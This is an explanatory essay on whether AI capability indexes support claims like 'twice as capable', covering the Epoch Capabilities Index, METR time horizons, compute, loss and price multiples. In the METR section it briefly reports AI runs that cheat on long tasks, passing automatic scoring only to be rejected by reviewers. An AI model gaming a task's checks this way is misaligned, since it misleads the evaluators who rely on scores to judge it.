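The releases were about four months apart. The gain from one release to the next rose from 3.6 to 5.4 points in the early version of the index but fell from 4.5 to 3.2 points in the later version, although the models had not changed. The 90% interval for o3 in the later version runs from about 144 to 149 and includes both estimates. The newest models also have intervals about 6 points wide, equal to almost half a year of progress at recent rates. The index is therefore a poor guide to whether progress sped up from one release to the next.

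### How the curve sets the intervals

Even with perfect data, the size of a gain would depend on the link function, the curve that converts the gap between capability and difficulty into a score. Suppose a company releases three models at yearly intervals, and they score 50%, 73% and 88% on the same benchmark. Here is how three curves would compare the two gains:

| Link function | Second gain compared with the first |
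|---|---|
| Logistic curve | equal |
| Straight line from 0% to 100% | 0.65 times as large |
| Asymmetric S-curve, score = exp(−e^(−x)) | 1.14 times as large |

Ho and colleagues tried replacing the logistic curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. When they repeatedly hid a tenth of the scores and predicted them from the rest, the two curves explained 86% and 87% of the variation. The benchmark scores therefore give little reason to prefer one curve, even though the curves imply different sizes for gains near the top and bottom of a benchmark.

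Using many benchmarks makes the index depend less on the choice of S-curve. Most models score in the middle of the range on at least some benchmarks, and there the curves nearly agree. The ranking of models and the general upward trend would probably look similar with any reasonable S-curve, but small differences between neighbouring models are less reliable.

A more serious problem is that the formula gives every benchmark the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. If each benchmark could have its own rising curve f_b, with score f_b(C), we could replace every capability C with x = e^C and every curve with f_b(ln x). The predicted scores would stay the same, but steady progress in C would become exponential progress in x. Any other order-preserving change to C could also be offset by adjusting the curves, so the scale would be ordinal, meaning that it would only rank capabilities.

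The intervals therefore depend on the assumption of a common shape, and it is hard to see why language puzzles, videos and long programming jobs should all share one. The formula predicts scores fairly well, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, but other smooth curves might also predict them fairly well.

Epoch AI nonetheless calls the scale linear, and says that in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. Ho and colleagues report a possible counterexample. In a version of their analysis that includes older models, the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, yet many people were less impressed by it. Ho and colleagues suggest that people had got used to the many releases in between, or that the estimates for older models are unreliable. Both explanations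 are plausible, but if we can always explain away impressions that don't fit the scale, then impressions can't be evidence that it is linear.

Epoch AI also warns that other important quantities may not rise linearly with the index. When the index launched, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks AI can complete. At that rate, a steady rise in the index would mean exponential growth in task length.

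### Rasch, two-parameter and Mokken models

The ECI formula comes from item response theory, a family of statistical models that use test answers to infer people's abilities and the difficulty of the questions. These models differ in how much they assume about the curves relating ability to the chance of a correct answer.

| | Rasch model | Two-parameter model (ECI) | Mokken scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
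| Assumption about the curves | logistic, with equal slopes | logistic, with different slopes | rising with ability |
| Effect of one extra unit of ability | multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question | multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on the question | undefined |
| Resulting scale | interval | interval, if the curves have the assumed shape | ordinal |

In the model Georg Rasch published in 1960, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on every question. We can therefore describe the gap between two people without saying which questions they answered. Ratings have the same property, and as with ratings, a ratio form of the model would fit the answers equally well.

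However, real questions often have different slopes, so test designers may have to discard many of them. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, a handbook chapter on school testing, notes that because the Rasch model fits poorly, test designers may have to choose between a scale that satisfies measurement theory and one that fits their data.

The two-parameter model fits more data because each question, or each benchmark in the ECI, has its own slope. But a unit of capability then no longer multiplies the odds of success by a fixed amount. It multiplies them by 2.7 on a benchmark with a slope of 1 and by 20 on one with a slope of 3.

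The curves can also cross. Suppose benchmark P has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, while Q has a difficulty of 1 and a slope of 3. A model with a capability of 0 would score 50% on P and 5% on Q, while a model with a capability of 3 would score 95% on P and 99.8% on Q. Q would therefore be much harder than P for the first model but slightly easier for the second. This reversal violates single cancellation, so we can't use conjoint measurement to show that the intervals are real.

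Mokken scaling assumes only that people with more ability do at least as well on each question. A stricter version also assumes that the questions have the same order of difficulty at every level of ability, so it can rank the questions as well as the people. Neither version measures how far apart two people are in ability, so neither could show whether AI progress had sped up.

A Rasch version of the ECI would have the clearest unit, but its developers would need benchmarks with nearly equal slopes across the whole range. Even then, the unit would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which may not be proportional to anything people want from AI.

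Moses quotes a pragmatic defence of treating ordinal scores as intervals. The psychometricians Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick argued in 1968 that the only meaningful way to evaluate this practice is by how useful the resulting scale is. Like Hand's operational approach, their argument supports using the index to forecast benchmark scores, but not claiming that progress doubled.

### The same problem in schools

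Schools have long faced a version of this problem when tracking children's learning over several years. They need to put easy tests for young children and hard tests for older ones on one scale, which testers call vertical scaling. According to Moses, the psychologist Louis Thurstone attempted something similar in 1925 with the Binet–Simon intelligence tests, which had separate questions for each age. On his common scale, the questions were bunched in some ranges and scarce in others.

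Different methods of vertical scaling can lead to opposite conclusions about the same children. With one method, the scale shrinks at higher grades, so learning seems to slow down and the gap between strong and weak pupils seems to narrow. With another, the scale expands and both effects reverse. The test results don't show which conclusion is right, because there is no separate measure of learning to check against.

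Small errors also compound when tests are linked in a chain. Suppose each link from one grade's test to the next makes gains look 10% larger than they should. After seven links, students learning at a steady pace would seem to be learning almost twice as fast as they were at the start. Benchmarks form a similar chain, because few models can get informative scores on both the oldest and the newest ones.

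The ECI also has much less data behind it than a typical school test, where thousands of pupils may answer each of several hundred questions. Another advantage of school tests, as Moses explains, is that their content comes from an outside source, such as a curriculum. The content of AI benchmarks depends partly on the models, because researchers want a new benchmark to be too hard for current models to solve completely, but not so hard that every model gets zero. When models improve in a new way, researchers also tend to write tests for that kind of ability.

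### The 2024 acceleration

To look for changes in the rate of progress, Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the best models at each date. The bend came in April 2024, when progress became 1.95 times as fast, rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI later repeated the analysis with 17 record-setting models and found that progress became 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1), rising from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. The two speed-ups are ratios of rates, so the choice of anchors does not affect them.

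A bend can appear by chance. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a real doubling within two or three months. But it also reported an acceleration in 38% of the simulations that had none, on average, so they recommend using it only to flag cases for further investigation. In the later analysis, Epoch AI resampled the data and found that the bent line did better than a straight line in 80% to 90% of the samples, depending on the criterion. It did not compare the bent line with smooth exponential growth.

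Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a more thorough check. It compares eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, mainly by how well each curve predicts the following six months. It also repeats the analysis on values interpolated between releases, so that more frequent releases don't look like faster progress. Progress sped up on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and an index of maths benchmarks. It was steady on the fourth, WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

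On the three measures where progress sped up, two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before they answer, first came out in September 2024, and their line was two to three times as steep. In a later update, Epoch AI puts the rates at 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

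Reasoning models can't be the whole explanation, though. Among the record-setting models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning, the score rose by only 1.4 points from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024. It then rose by 10 points in the eleven months to GPT-4.5. The early scores are uncertain by several points, but this looks like an acceleration among non-reasoning models. Better training or a change in the benchmarks could have caused it.

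#### Steeper benchmarks

Many new benchmarks appeared in 2024, mostly for maths, programming and other multi-step work. In the ECI calculation, benchmarks from 2024 onwards are on average about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Multi-step tasks tend to have steep slopes because they magnify small gains, as bundled questions do.

A steep slope distorts the results only if the calculation estimates it wrongly. Older models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, so few models have informative scores on both old and new ones, and the penalty on extreme values pulls the slopes down. Without the penalty, the new benchmarks come out about twice as steep as the old ones instead of 1.5 times. If two is the right figure, gains on the new benchmarks look about a third too large, and correcting for this would reduce a speed-up of 1.85 times to about 1.4 times. This correction is rough, and the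 estimates without the penalty may be worse, since the penalty is meant to prevent wild values. For this error to explain the whole acceleration, the calculation would have to underestimate the new slopes by 46% relative to the old ones.

#### A different mix of skills

The index could also speed up because new benchmarks measure different skills. Suppose AI models gain one unit of knowledge and two units of reasoning every year. If the early benchmarks mostly test knowledge and the later ones mostly test reasoning, the index will rise by about one unit a year at first and about two units a year later. The rate of progress will seem to double, although neither skill is improving any faster.

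The WeirdML result fits this explanation, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and its index showed no acceleration. But Epoch AI offers another reason, that developers' recent training has not focused on working with so few attempts and no tools. WeirdML also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would be hard to detect. The maths index did accelerate, but it combines a benchmark from 2021 with much harder ones from 2024 and 2025, so it could have the same problem as the ECI.

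Epoch AI's own conclusion is similarly limited. The three measures on which progress sped up concentrate on maths and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Progress may not have sped up in other kinds of work.

#### Checks that could help

To test whether companies were training models for particular benchmarks, Ho and colleagues compared capability estimates from benchmarks that leading companies report with estimates from benchmarks those companies don't report. Estimates from the reported benchmarks were 0.12 units higher, equal to two or three months of progress, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. This result is some reassurance about cheating and selective reporting, but not about whether benchmark designers changed what they were testing.

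We also can't tell from the simulations whether the acceleration is real or came from the method, because in them the benchmarks kept getting harder at a steady rate while the models sped up. A better simulation would change the slopes or the mix of skills in 2024 and keep the models' progress steady. Researchers could also recalculate the real index using only benchmarks that are older than the model in question, or using several link functions. If the acceleration disappeared, that would be strong evidence that it came from the method. If it remained, the case for a real acceleration would be stronger, though all the versions could still share a bias towards maths and programming.

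On current evidence, AI models probably began to improve faster at maths and programming tests around 2024. The estimate of "almost twice as fast" is much less certain. Even its wide interval of 1.3 to 3.1 times covers only sampling uncertainty, not the possibility that the formula or its curves are wrong.

### What the common factor measures

The ECI also assumes that one number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI's main evidence is that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. It reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. These correlations support a single ranking, but they use only the order of the scores, so they can't show that equal differences in ECI score are equal differences in capability.

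Ho and colleagues found exceptions. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. They cite Greg Burnham's finding that two numbers explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to the ECI, and Burnham named the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths. Epoch AI now publishes separate indexes for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with 160 for maths and 155 overall has maths results typical of a model with 160 overall.

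High correlations can also have a simpler cause than a general ability. In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, reading, arithmetic and running speed would correlate, because older children are better at all three. A single common factor extracted from the results would mostly measure age.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examines construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the attribute it is supposed to measure. Kearns argues that when researchers apply standard factor models from psychology to benchmark scores, the "capabilities" they extract are often proxies for model size, meaning the number of parameters. Kearns found the same weakness in a method from computer science that summarises benchmark scores and uses the summaries to predict performance on new tasks.

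In Kearns's alternative, a model's size helps to predict its capabilities, which in turn predict its benchmark scores, with some allowance for measurement error. After adjusting for complexity, this version fitted results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, better than the psychologists' version did, and it no longer had one dominant factor that tracked size. It also predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks more accurately than the computer scientists' version did.

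The ECI partly fits this pattern. Epoch AI's scores for Meta's original LLaMA models rise steadily with size, from 96 at 7 billion parameters to 110 at 65 billion. But the index can't be measuring size alone. Llama 3-8B, from 2024, scores 116, about the same as the 114 for Llama 2-70B, a 2023 model with almost nine times as many parameters.

Whether a model improved through size or better training may not matter to someone who only wants to know which model will do better on a typical benchmark. It matters more when the index is used to estimate abilities that nobody has tested. A higher index is good evidence about those abilities if it comes from a larger model that improves at almost everything, but not if it comes from training on maths and programming that may hardly change the model's other abilities. The ECI formula can give both models the same increase because it uses only benchmark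 scores.

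## Task time horizons

The ECI has an arbitrary zero and unit, so nobody can tell from a score of 150 what a model can do. METR instead rates AI systems in minutes of human work. If a system has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Zero minutes is a true zero, and two hours is twice as long as one hour in any unit, so the time horizon looks like the ratio scale that "twice as capable" requires.

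### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR begins with tasks that a computer can score. Time Horizon 1.1, the suite behind most of the published estimates, has 228 of them, drawn from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures the length of a task. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks as quickly as they can. Typically about four people attempt each task, and its length is the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow attempt affects a geometric mean less than an ordinary mean. For the 29% of tasks without valid timings, METR uses an expert's estimate.

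METR then runs each AI system six times on every task, with software that lets the model use tools. Reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating. The system is usually several times faster than a person, but the time it takes doesn't count.

The last step is to fit a curve for each system:

log odds of success = a − b × log₂(t),

where t is the task's length in minutes. The number a is the log odds on a one-minute task, and b is how much the log odds fall each time the length doubles. At a success rate of 50% the log odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is

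h₅₀ = 2^(a/b) minutes.

Jacob Hilton's *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* lists the fitted values for early systems. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, *a* is 4.13 and *b* is 0.70. Dividing *a* by *b* gives a time horizon of 5.9 doublings of one minute, or about an hour.

A model with a two-hour horizon may consistently succeed at some two-hour tasks and consistently fail at others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5, for example, has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time at about a third of them, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Test designers also can't make a task longer by bundling shorter ones, because METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

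### Horizons and doubling times

GPT-4, from March 2023, has a horizon of about 4 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, METR reported 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had expected the best horizon at the end of 2026 to be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

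On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), an update with longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports, citing The Information, that systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
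|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| After 2023, on Time Horizon 1.1 | 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158) | 7 times (5 to 11) |
| November 2026 update | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The middle row comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* and the last from Faisal. An earlier essay, *METR Time Horizons*, also put recent growth at about ten times a year, but forecast that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of computing spending. The November figure shows no slowdown yet.

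### When models outgrow the tasks

To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that a system often fails. If the system succeeds at nearly everything, many different curves fit the results equally well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives an example from a different set of tests, in which the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Astra had solved nearly everything on the shorter benchmarks, and its fitted horizon was 150 minutes. The researchers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate fell to about 19 minutes, even though Astra had answered no new questions.

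In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's capabilities. It still concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based this conclusion on the trend in earlier models, information from Anthropic and the model's poor choices on an open-ended research task.

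Longer tasks supply the missing failures but introduce other errors. Paying professionals to work on a test for a week is expensive, so more of the long tasks have lengths that are estimated rather than measured. If METR overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks by a factor of two, the newest systems would appear to have gained an extra doubling, or about four months of progress. Cheating is also a problem on long tasks. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs that the automatic scoring had passed.

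### What twice the horizon means

METR currently estimates the time horizons of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at 293 and 719 minutes. The statement "Opus 4.6 has about 2.5 times the horizon of Opus 4.5" passes the invariance test, but it compares task lengths and doesn't show that Opus 4.6 is 2.5 times as capable. Similarly, the height of a mercury column has a true zero, but a column twice as high doesn't mean that the room is twice as hot.

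The measured horizons fit both a scale on which capability is proportional to minutes and one on which it rises by one unit with each doubling. On the first scale, Opus 4.6 added 426 minutes' worth of capability in two and a half months, more than the 293 minutes that all earlier progress had produced, which is hard to believe. The second scale gives a result that sounds more reasonable: Opus 4.6 added 1.3 units, compared with about 12.5 between GPT-2, whose horizon was at most a few seconds, and Opus 4.5.

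Nguyen and Fithian tested part of the second assumption. In METR's formula, each doubling of task length adds the same amount of difficulty for AI systems. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve, the same for every system, and fitted its shape to the results. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The flexible curve predicted held-out results better on all 12 of their measures, though for most individual systems the improvement was within the margin of error.

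They also found that the logarithms of METR's horizons almost exactly match the abilities their model assigns to the systems before converting them to minutes. So the slope of METR's trend may be a decent guide to progress on that ability scale, even where the minutes are wrong. As with any Rasch model, the scale has equal intervals only if the statistical model is right.

The ratio between two horizons can also depend on the success rate. Here are two invented models:

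| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 60 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Slope b (fall in log odds per doubling of length) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 80% horizon | 12 minutes | 11 minutes |

At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log odds are 1.39. Model A reaches this on tasks 1.39/0.6 = 2.3 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon of 60 minutes, which gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes. Model B needs tasks 1.39/0.4 = 3.5 doublings shorter than its 50% horizon of 120 minutes, which gives about 11 minutes. B's horizon is therefore twice A's at 50% but slightly shorter at 80%. The curves cross at 15 minutes, where both models succeed 77% of the time, so A is the better choice for shorter tasks and B for longer ones.

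If every system had the same slope, the ratio of two systems' horizons would be the same at every success rate. Nguyen and Fithian found that a shared slope predicted held-out results better than separate slopes on 11 of their 12 measures, so some apparent crossings may be noise.

The 80% figures are also sensitive to the choice of curve. A system's results on very easy tasks can change the slope of the whole logistic curve, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). For recent models, reasonable alternatives lower the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raise the 80% horizon by up to 100%.

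### Three readings of the exponential trend

The philosopher Toby Ord proposes that a long task is a chain of short steps, and that a system has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of steps. As with radioactive decay, success then halves with every additional h₅₀ of length:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h₅₀).

On this reading, a system with twice the horizon fails half as often per minute of human work. This is a real ratio because minutes of work add up and the failure rate has a true zero. It measures reliability, on the assumption that every step is equally difficult.

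Hilton starts from the hardest step. A longer task is more likely to contain a very hard one, so imagine that the task draws random numbers in proportion to its length, the system draws some in proportion to its strength, and whichever has the highest number wins. This gives the Bradley–Terry formula, with the task as the opponent:

chance of success = h₅₀ / (h₅₀ + t).

Doubling the horizon now doubles the odds of success on every task. The two formulas agree closely on short tasks but not on long ones:

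| Task length | Constant failure rate | Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter of the horizon | 84% | 80% |
| Equal to the horizon | 50% | 50% |
| 4 times the horizon | 6% | 20% |
| 8 times the horizon | 0.4% | 11% |

Hilton's formula implies a slope b of 0.69 for every system. The fitted slopes for 14 early AI systems range from 0.49 to 0.78, and most are a little below 0.69, as we would expect if human times are a noisy measure of difficulty. Hilton accepts that both formulas are too simple. Ord's leaves out systems' ability to recover from small errors, and Hilton's leaves out the chance that they fail on a step that isn't the hardest. Ord replied that the constant failure rate was a first approximation, and that he expected something better to replace it.

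The repeated runs are evidence against a literal version of either formula, because both give all tasks of the same length the same chance of success. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task, its six runs would all succeed or all fail on about 3% of those tasks, but they did so on about two thirds. Across all systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that the runs on a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from task length alone. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty for a given system.

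On the third reading, the time horizon grows exponentially because the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, while AI systems improve at a steady rate. For example, each level of difficulty might take people twice as long as the one below, perhaps because each further decision doubles the number of dead ends. If AI systems gain one level every four months, their time horizon then doubles every four months. The nearly straight parts of Nguyen and Fithian's curve fit this reading. However, Nguyen and Fithian warn that the relationship between time and difficulty could be different for tasks longer than a day.

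The same trend can therefore mean that failure rates are halving, that odds are doubling or that systems are improving at a steady pace. A system with finite capability would have an infinite horizon if it could do any task people can do, however long. For this reason, METR notes that horizons might eventually grow faster than exponentially. How much faster is uncertain, and varying this assumption moves one forecast of automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

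### METR's own list of limitations

In January 2026 METR published a list of limitations by one of the main authors of the original study. The author had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, and saw little sense in caring whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best. The list also warns against these inferences:

- A horizon in one field does not carry over to another. Horizons for maths are similar to those for software, but those for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter.
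- A 50% horizon of some length does not mean that people can delegate all shorter tasks. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more.
- Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation. If a system needs help half as often, each remaining failure may be more complicated and take longer to fix.
- Nobody can yet estimate 99% horizons. That would take about 300 very varied tasks at each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them.
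- It is unclear what a horizon of months or years would mean. Most long projects involve other people, and none of the tasks do.

The author stands by the long-run trend, because errors of a factor of two in single estimates matter little when horizons span several orders of magnitude. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, largely agrees. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. However, a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger professionals to the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

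Hilton's list also includes a curve fitted to the human testers' results, with a = 2.55 and b = 0.39, which gives them a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours. They evidently failed many of the longer tasks, and METR sets task lengths from successful attempts alone. A typical tester would probably fail a 12-hour task, so a 12-hour horizon does not compare a model with a typical tester.

The human curve is also flatter than the one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two cross as in the invented example. The testers have the longer horizon at 50% success, about 93 minutes to Claude's 60, but at 80% Claude's is longer, about 15 minutes to 8. METR says that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task, so the 80% result is weak evidence that Claude was more reliable than professionals on short tasks. For the same reason, METR leaves failures out of the task lengths. Counting failures would raise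 AI horizons by 28% to 47%, according to ErnestScribbler.

### Criticisms and replies

Critics most often object to the small number of long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score for tasks of two to four hours rested on six samples, mostly cybersecurity contests. A company could therefore lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR concedes that developers can raise scores by training on anything a computer can grade, and it has since added tasks.

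*You're gonna need a bigger boat* calls the confidence intervals "egregious" and the chart misleading for hiding them. A reply on METR's behalf accepts that the intervals are wide and that Opus 4.6 was too capable for the tasks to measure accurately. But most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together. If the suite is too easy, every horizon is too long. METR can therefore estimate the ratio between two horizons more precisely than either horizon alone.

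Others object to what people infer from the chart. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that many who share the chart imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon does not imply that AI can automate jobs, because its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and its human testers are more like new hires than employees who know a project well.

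*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data on work inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% success, the horizons based on company data are roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The extrapolated horizons for matching models are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

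Part of the gap could come from the conversion, because METR did not test these models on tasks long enough to confirm it. Impossible requests could also contribute. If more than a fifth of the tasks employees assigned were impossible, even a perfect system would never reach 80% success, and its 80% horizon would be zero. Even so, factors of 33 and 41 are far larger than the usual error in METR's estimates, and given METR's own list, we would expect a large difference between tidy tests and office work.

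A model's time horizon depends as much on the test conditions as on the kind of work. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. GPT-5.5's horizon was about three minutes, and horizons measured this way have doubled roughly once a year since 2019.

In its November update, METR also tests work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design tasks, METR rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These grades are ordinal, so they can't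 show whether judgement is improving faster or slower than coding.

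## Multiples of compute, cost and human work

Some statements of the form "N times more" pass the invariance test easily, because they count operations, dollars or hours, which are all on ratio scales. These are the main ones that people make about AI:

| Measure | What stays fixed | What the multiple compares |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | the way of counting operations | the operations that went into two models |
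| Prediction error | the text | how badly two models predict it |
| Effective compute | the result | the operations that two training methods need |
| Price of a score | the score | the lowest price at two dates |
| Human time saved | the job | hours of work with and without AI |

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute for notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year.

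Even with physical quantities, the multiple depends on what we count. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65% more of one kind of AI chip in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of the chips shipped doubled because the newer ones were more powerful. Epoch AI also estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times because it also depends on memory and communication between chips.

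On the original scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, so quadrupling compute adds a fixed amount to a model's score rather than quadrupling it. At the average slope Ho and colleagues found for Meta's Llama models, each tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units, a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### Prediction error and its floor

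Language models train by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Their error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of zero would mean the model was always certain and right, so loss looks like a ratio scale.

No model can reach zero on ordinary text, however, because most sentences could continue in several sensible ways. The lowest achievable loss is therefore a floor somewhere above zero. For their text, Gundlach and colleagues put it at 1.9, and they subtract it before comparing methods. Suppose one model has a loss of 2.3 and its successor has 2.1:

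| Assumed floor | First model's avoidable error | Second model's avoidable error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 times |
| 1.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.7 times |
| 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 times |
| 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 times |

Researchers can't observe the floor directly, so they estimate it by fitting a curve to the losses of models of different sizes and finding where the curve would level off. A small error in the estimate matters most for the best models, just as errors in an answer key matter most when a benchmark is nearly solved.

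Halving the avoidable error also takes far more than twice the compute. The error falls as a power of compute, and Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093, so the same improvement can be described as half the error or about 1,700 times the compute. They cite another study that used different text and tokens and found an exponent of 0.154, at which halving the error would take 90 times the compute.

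### Effective compute

Better training methods get the same result from fewer operations. If an old method needs six times as many operations as a new one to reach some result, the new method's compute-equivalent gain is six. Effective compute is the amount of compute the old method would have needed to reach the same result. A company that uses four times as much compute as before, with a method that is six times as efficient, has 24 times as much effective compute.

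Ho and colleagues estimate that each year developers need about six times less training compute to reach the same capability. They first looked at three generations of Llama models. Within each generation, Meta used the same method at several sizes, so the differences in capability show the effect of compute alone. On average, capability rose by 0.168 units for each unit of the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models at each date, capability also rose by 0.297 units a year more than the growth in compute could explain. The yearly gain is then

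e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6.

The exponent is a ratio of differences, so it depends on the spacing of the capability scale but not on its zero or unit. In principle, we only need to know when an old and a new method produce equally capable models. But nobody has retrained today's best models with old methods, so we have to extrapolate along a line that is straight only on a particular scale.

The estimated gains are highly uncertain, ranging from 1 to 50 times a year. The three Llama generations separately imply gains of 5, 4 and 20 times a year. When Ho and colleagues followed the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9 times a year.

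The formula also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small Transformers, the design behind current language models, and small LSTMs, an older design. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times less to reach a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the computing budgets of 2023, they estimate that even an early version of the Transformer would need 352 times less.

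The choice of older method for comparison can make progress seem to happen when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains a larger Transformer every year without changing its method. Its gain over LSTMs grows each year, because the gap between the two designs widens with size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of Transformers with one modern improvement would show growth of about 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Relative to ordinary Transformers, the gain would stay at 2 times, with 0% growth. Both figures are correct, so an estimate of algorithmic progress is incomplete unless it names the older method.

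Gains from separate improvements can't always be multiplied together, either. In the same experiments, the individual gains over the LSTM multiplied to 21.7, but the improvements together gave only 7.9.

### The price of a fixed score

The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). For five benchmarks in maths, science and games, they found the cheapest way to reach a given score at each date. In January 2025, one of OpenAI's o3 models could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could reach the same score for about 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold fall.

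This multiple needs only an ordinal scale of performance. We have to know which models reach 75%, but not how much better 75% is than 60%. The same is true of effective compute and time savings when researchers measure them directly. In each case, the ratio compares the resources needed to reach the same performance.

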